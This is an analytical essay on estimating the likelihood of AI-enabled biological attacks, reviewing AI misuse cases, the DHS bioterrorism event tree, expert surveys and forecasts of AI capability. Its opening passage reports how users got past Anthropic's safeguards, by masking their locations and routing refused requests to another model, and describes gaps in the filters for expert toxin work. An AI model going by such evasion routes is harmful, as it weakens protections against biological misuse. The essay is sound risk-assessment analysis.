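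Anthropic describes five cases, several with links to state research programmes in countries where it does not offer its services. In one, a platform serving virologists hid its users' locations and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters confined that researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mostly clerical help. The filters hardly intervened in the two cases involving venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had built them to stop beginners from making known weapons rather than to stop experts from studying new compounds.

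The company's choice of attacker thus determined its safeguards. Its filters, designed with beginners in mind, worked roughly as intended but still let through the kind of work an expert might misuse.

These cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. When it examined a month of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. But scientists might contribute to a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

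The cases also reduce the disagreement between the two sides. Arnold and Mauroni want assessors to focus more on states with weapons programmes and less on imagined attacks using AI. If scientists in state programmes are using AI for dual-use research, assessors may need to study state programmes and AI misuse together. Evidence that AI is helping such a programme would raise the rating of a state attack, but not of an attack by a lone beginner.

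#### The experts' roundtable

More than 50 specialists from universities, industry and government discussed these questions in Washington in June 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that they did not settle whether general-purpose models or design tools mattered more. Some participants stressed general-purpose models, which could give more people access to biological knowledge, and others stressed design tools, which could extend what experts can do.

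The participants agreed more readily that testing was too slow. One pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. The Boston trial was faster, with results published about six months after its last session, but Hong and colleagues still had to add two new models before the trial ended.

The Federation of American Scientists drew the lesson that policymakers should avoid overconfidence in either direction. A model's impressive answers do not prove that someone could put them into practice, and today's obstacles may not last. This is sensible, but an assessor still needs a way to fill in the likelihood column. A practical response would be to date each rating and to rate the lone beginner, the expert group and the state separately, so that new evidence about one attacker does not change the ratings of the others.

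### What would change each side's mind

A new laboratory trial could change the doubters' minds. METR suggests that a gain of 15 percentage points would help show what such a result means for policy. If about 6% of beginners succeed without AI, that gain would mean roughly 21% succeed with it, and a trial as large as the Boston one would probably detect the difference. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with the cost of many safeguards, and METR would like a trial about every six months.

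Smaller planning exercises are unlikely to persuade anyone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one from November 2026, in which the developer Reflection gave people five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic influenza virus, using either its own model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The comparison helps Reflection judge whether releasing its model adds to the danger, but it does not measure how much either model helps compared with the internet. Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant, and its laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

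Those who worry about beginners should lower their estimates if a large trial with the latest models and participants trained to use them well again finds little or no gain. The finding would be stronger if it also held for people with some laboratory experience. Answering the concern about experts would still require trials with expert teams or evidence that agents' designs usually fail when someone tries to make them.

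Arnold and Mauroni's objection is partly about intent, so a laboratory result alone might not satisfy them. Sundaram also asks who would want to carry out such an attack, and why, even with every tool available. Evidence of a real plot in which AI supplied a missing skill would be hard for the doubters to dismiss. There would be reason to lower the likelihood rating of an AI-assisted epidemic if intelligence agencies kept finding that people who want mass casualties choose guns, bombs and chemicals even when capable AI is easy to get. Agencies might need years to establish such a pattern, and the models would have changed by then.

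## How well past likelihood estimates have held up

For about 20 years, specialists have been estimating how likely catastrophic attacks are within a given period, and some of those periods have now ended.

The most elaborate estimates came from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006 to guide spending on biodefence. At the department's request, the National Research Council, an independent scientific adviser to the US government, set up a committee to review the assessment.

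### The bioterrorism event tree

The DHS assessment ranked 28 biological agents by how many people terrorists might kill with them. Five committee members explain that 27 were natural pathogens and one was a drug-resistant form of anthrax (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*).

DHS used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each stage of an attack. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) lists 17 stages. The first is how often terrorists attempt an attack. They then choose one of eight kinds of target, an agent and a way of spreading it, before obtaining, growing, processing and transporting the agent. The authorities may intercept them at four of the stages. Experts, most of them from the contractor Battelle, supplied probabilities for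 the branches, and a computer multiplied these along each path.

Assuming that terrorists used a given agent, a typical path had a probability of around one in 10 billion and led to tens of thousands of deaths. A path that led to 50,000 deaths would therefore add 0.000005 expected deaths to the agent's total. One agent had 192,928 paths.

No record of attacks could confirm a probability of one in 10 billion. The committee could check only whether DHS had combined the experts' judgements sensibly, and it concluded that DHS had not.

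### What the review found wrong

The committee objected mainly that DHS treated terrorists' decisions as random events. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the expected deaths from using it would rise in DHS's model, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same. Gerald Brown, a committee member, later developed this objection with Cox.

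DHS had also divided every result by the total risk from all 28 agents, without disclosing the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were only two agents, anthrax with 600 expected deaths and smallpox with 300. The assessment would show only their shares, two-thirds and one-third. If better alarms cut the expected deaths to 200 and 100, the shares would stay the same, so an official could not tell from the assessment that the risk had fallen.

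The mathematics also contained mistakes. One formula estimated how many attacks terrorists would complete before the authorities stopped them. If the terrorists have a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, the right answer is 10. The original formula gave 1.25, and a corrected version the committee received later gave 91.

Parnell and colleagues applied the event-tree method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to it choosing planes, so multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This criticism is only partly fair, because an event tree adds up thousands of unlikely paths and the sum can be large. But it is a good reason not to dismiss a scenario just because its own probability is tiny.

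The National Research Council recommended that nobody base decisions on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessment of biological threats until DHS had corrected it. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the council proposed models in which terrorists see the defences and then choose whatever does the most damage. It also suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and look for weaknesses that officials have missed.

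Like Brown and Cox's advice, these alternatives would help a government choose between defences but would not give it a likelihood to put in a register. The committee even wanted DHS to drop the first stage of the tree, the frequency of attacks.

### What the department did

DHS (2008) agreed with most of the committee's conclusions and said it could act on them, but it rejected the four recommendations behind the overall verdict as substantially flawed. It acknowledged only one mathematical error, in the formula for repeated attacks, and said it had not affected the results. The formula changed the frequency of attacks for every agent, so its effect disappeared when DHS divided by the total.

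This defence also supports the committee's complaint about the hidden total. DHS thought the error could have changed the absolute risk by a factor of two, and the committee thought by a factor of ten, but readers of the assessment would not have noticed a change of either size.

DHS had a stronger reply about terrorists' decisions. It said intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when estimating probabilities. It also doubted that terrorists would know which attack would kill the most people, since the government could not always predict this with its own models. Assuming that attackers always find the deadliest option is useful for testing defences, but it probably overstates what most groups can do.

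The department added that a simpler scoring method had confirmed 75–80% of its ranking. This suggests that the ranking did not depend entirely on the event tree, but it does not show that the ranking was right, because both methods could share a mistaken assumption.

In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. It kept the event tree but added economic, environmental and agricultural damage to the 2008 edition of its risk assessment. The department also set up working groups of specialists from other agencies and the intelligence services, according to *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The 2011 edition still used probabilistic risk assessment and supplied the secret likelihood estimates for the first Strategic National Risk Assessment.

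The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has kept the probabilities in its assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with what has happened since. The assessments had a limited effect on planning. The GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 of them since 2004, and that they had directly informed two of the 12 response plans the auditors examined.

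### Surveys whose deadlines have passed

Expert surveys are easier to check because their results are public. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, US Senator Richard Lugar (2005) asked specialists to estimate the chance of an attack with each kind of CBRN weapon within five and ten years. Fox News (2005) reported that 85 specialists in nonproliferation and national security took part. They put the chance of at least one such attack at about 50% over five years and as high as 70% over ten.

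The Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005) reports that survey respondents put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at a median of 20% and an average of 29%. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a US research laboratory, reproduces the survey's other ten-year averages, which were 40% for a radiological attack, 33% for a biological one and 31% for a chemical one. It also reports that 62% of respondents put the chance of a nuclear attack between 10% and 50%.

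The passage it reproduces describes these estimates as the chances of an attack on the United States, but Lugar had asked about attacks anywhere in the world. A reader who believed the passage would greatly overestimate how likely the experts thought an attack on the United States was.

By 2015, nobody had carried out a nuclear attack, a radiological attack on a city or a biological attack with mass casualties. The chemical forecast is harder to score. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, but it happened in a civil war, so someone interested only in terrorism might not count it.

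The average five-year estimate for a nuclear attack was 16%, so the experts themselves thought one unlikely in that period. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, was therefore too harsh when it argued, near the end of the first five years, that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the estimates to be valid. Over ten years, if the three risks were independent, the averages implied a 29% chance of no nuclear, radiological or biological attack (0.71 × 0.60 × 0.67). The absence of such attacks over the decade is therefore mild evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, but it does not refute them.

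Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, surveyed participants on the likelihood of biological attacks to help governments judge the security risks of biological research. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Participants' estimates of the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years ranged from 1% to 100%, with a mean of 57.5%.

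No attack of that kind was publicly known to have happened by 2025. Anyone who answered 100% was wrong, but an answer of 57.5% allowed a 42.5% chance of this outcome. The spread is more informative than the mean because it shows that participants disagreed about whether an attack was nearly impossible or certain.

Some forecasts are worded so that no outcome can refute them. In 2008, a US commission warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency" (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). Terrorists carried out no mass-casualty attack with such a weapon in that time. The commission may have been wrong, or governments may have done enough to prevent an attack.

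### Why years without an attack prove little

If an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of 20 years without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%. An assessor who gave the attack 1% a year would therefore expect to see nothing in two decades. So would someone who gave it a tenth of that:

| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of 20 years without one |
|---|---|
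| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 12% |

Twenty years without an attack are good evidence against an estimate of 10% a year, but they barely distinguish 1% from 0.1%. An official who initially thought these two lower figures were equally likely to be right should still give the 1% figure a 45% chance after those 20 years. Statisticians would usually need about 300 years without an attack before they rejected an estimate of 1%.

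An attack would be much more informative, but a register is supposed to help before the first attack. If an attack happened in the first year, the official should raise the chance that the 1% figure is right from 50% to 91%, because the attack would be ten times as likely under that figure.

The record may also be incomplete. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. According to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment*, investigators did not identify the contamination as deliberate until a year later, when the commune collapsed. Authorities would probably investigate more thoroughly if an epidemic killed thousands, but they might still be unable to show whether someone had started it on purpose.

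### Forecasts about AI and biology

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how these estimates would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

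The median expert thought that the yearly risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the second estimate fell to 0.4%.

Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts stood by their own figures, they should have multiplied their estimate of the risk by five almost immediately, without learning anything new about terrorists. Over the two years that the UK uses for attacks, the chance would rise from 0.6% to 3%, one column to the right on the British matrix. (The comparison is only rough, because the survey covers the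 whole world.)

The same institute later found an error in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the Boston laboratory trial with beginners. These were the median predictions for the share who would complete the core tasks:

| Group | With the internet only | With AI as well |
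|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were too small to be sure that the difference in accuracy was real.

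Forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a test of virology knowledge and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Making every AI forecast more alarming in response to the first error would have made the second worse. The 1.5% figure is also less convincing now, because the experts gave it before anyone knew how poorly a model's test score might predict its usefulness in a laboratory.

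#### How far AI forecasts fell short

Most experts had expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. AI had already matched the virologists, and the Forecasting Research Institute thought it likely that AI could already give strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats too.

The superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial's result most accurately but, like the experts, expected some of these abilities to arrive years later than they did. They may be good at judging how often beginners fail, which has changed little for decades, but bad at judging a technology that improves every few months. If a register needs both judgements, its compilers should not assume a group with a good record on one will be reliable on the other.

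For ratings that depend on what AI can do, slow updating is a bigger danger than a poor initial estimate. If experts expect a capability in 2030 but it arrives in 2027, a two-year rating based on their forecast could be out of date before the next edition. Assessors can reduce this problem by making the rating conditional, such as 0.3% with today's models and 1.5% if a new laboratory trial finds a large benefit to beginners. They would then only need to notice when AI reaches that level, rather than predict the date.

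If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the later survey's forecasters would raise their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. They expected only 11% of the AI group to succeed even in 2030. Given how early AI matched the virologists, a government should be ready for the 25% success rate to come sooner than the forecasters expected.

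### What assessors can check

Capability forecasts are the easiest to score, because a test or trial shows within a few years whether they were right. Officials can use the results to decide whose technical judgements deserve more weight, but they can't use them to decide who is better at judging attackers' intent.

Assessors could also test their forecasting on smaller incidents. They could forecast how many people police will arrest for trying to make ricin next year, or how many suspicious orders DNA companies will report, and then compare the forecasts with the counts. Failed attempts are especially useful because they show where attackers get stuck, but the Strategic National Risk Assessment based its frequencies for biological and chemical attacks only on successful ones. Success at forecasting small incidents may not mean that estimates for catastrophic attacks are accurate, because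 those attacks could involve different people and skills.

A government could also check all the estimates in its register together. If it gave 40 unrelated risks a 10% chance each over five years, about four should happen in that time. If 12 happened, the estimates were clearly too low. This would test the assessors' general judgement, but they could be accurate about floods and power failures and still badly wrong about nerve agents.

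#### Agreement between raters

Likelihood estimates can easily be compared with each other before any event occurs. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of participants put the chance of a large outbreak at or below 0.005%, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 200, so many participants must have been far from the truth, though nobody can say which ones. GovAI notes that analysts of nuclear terrorism have also reached very different conclusions with similar models.

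Forecasters agree more where there are past cases to learn from. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters generally gave lower chances of a biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The gap was smallest for natural pathogens, where the two groups' medians were 1% and 0.85%.

But forecasters can agree and still be wrong. When Parry and colleagues told participants the trial results and showed them one another's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together. They converged partly because they learned from the trial, and perhaps partly because they deferred to the group, as with the reviewers who saw Righetti's figures before giving their own. Assessors can separate the two effects by collecting estimates privately, releasing the new evidence, and collecting estimates again before anyone sees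 the others' answers.

None of these checks tests estimates of the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. If one forecaster puts that chance at 1% and another at 0.01%, and the first is right, there is still a 67% chance that neither will see an attack in a 40-year career.
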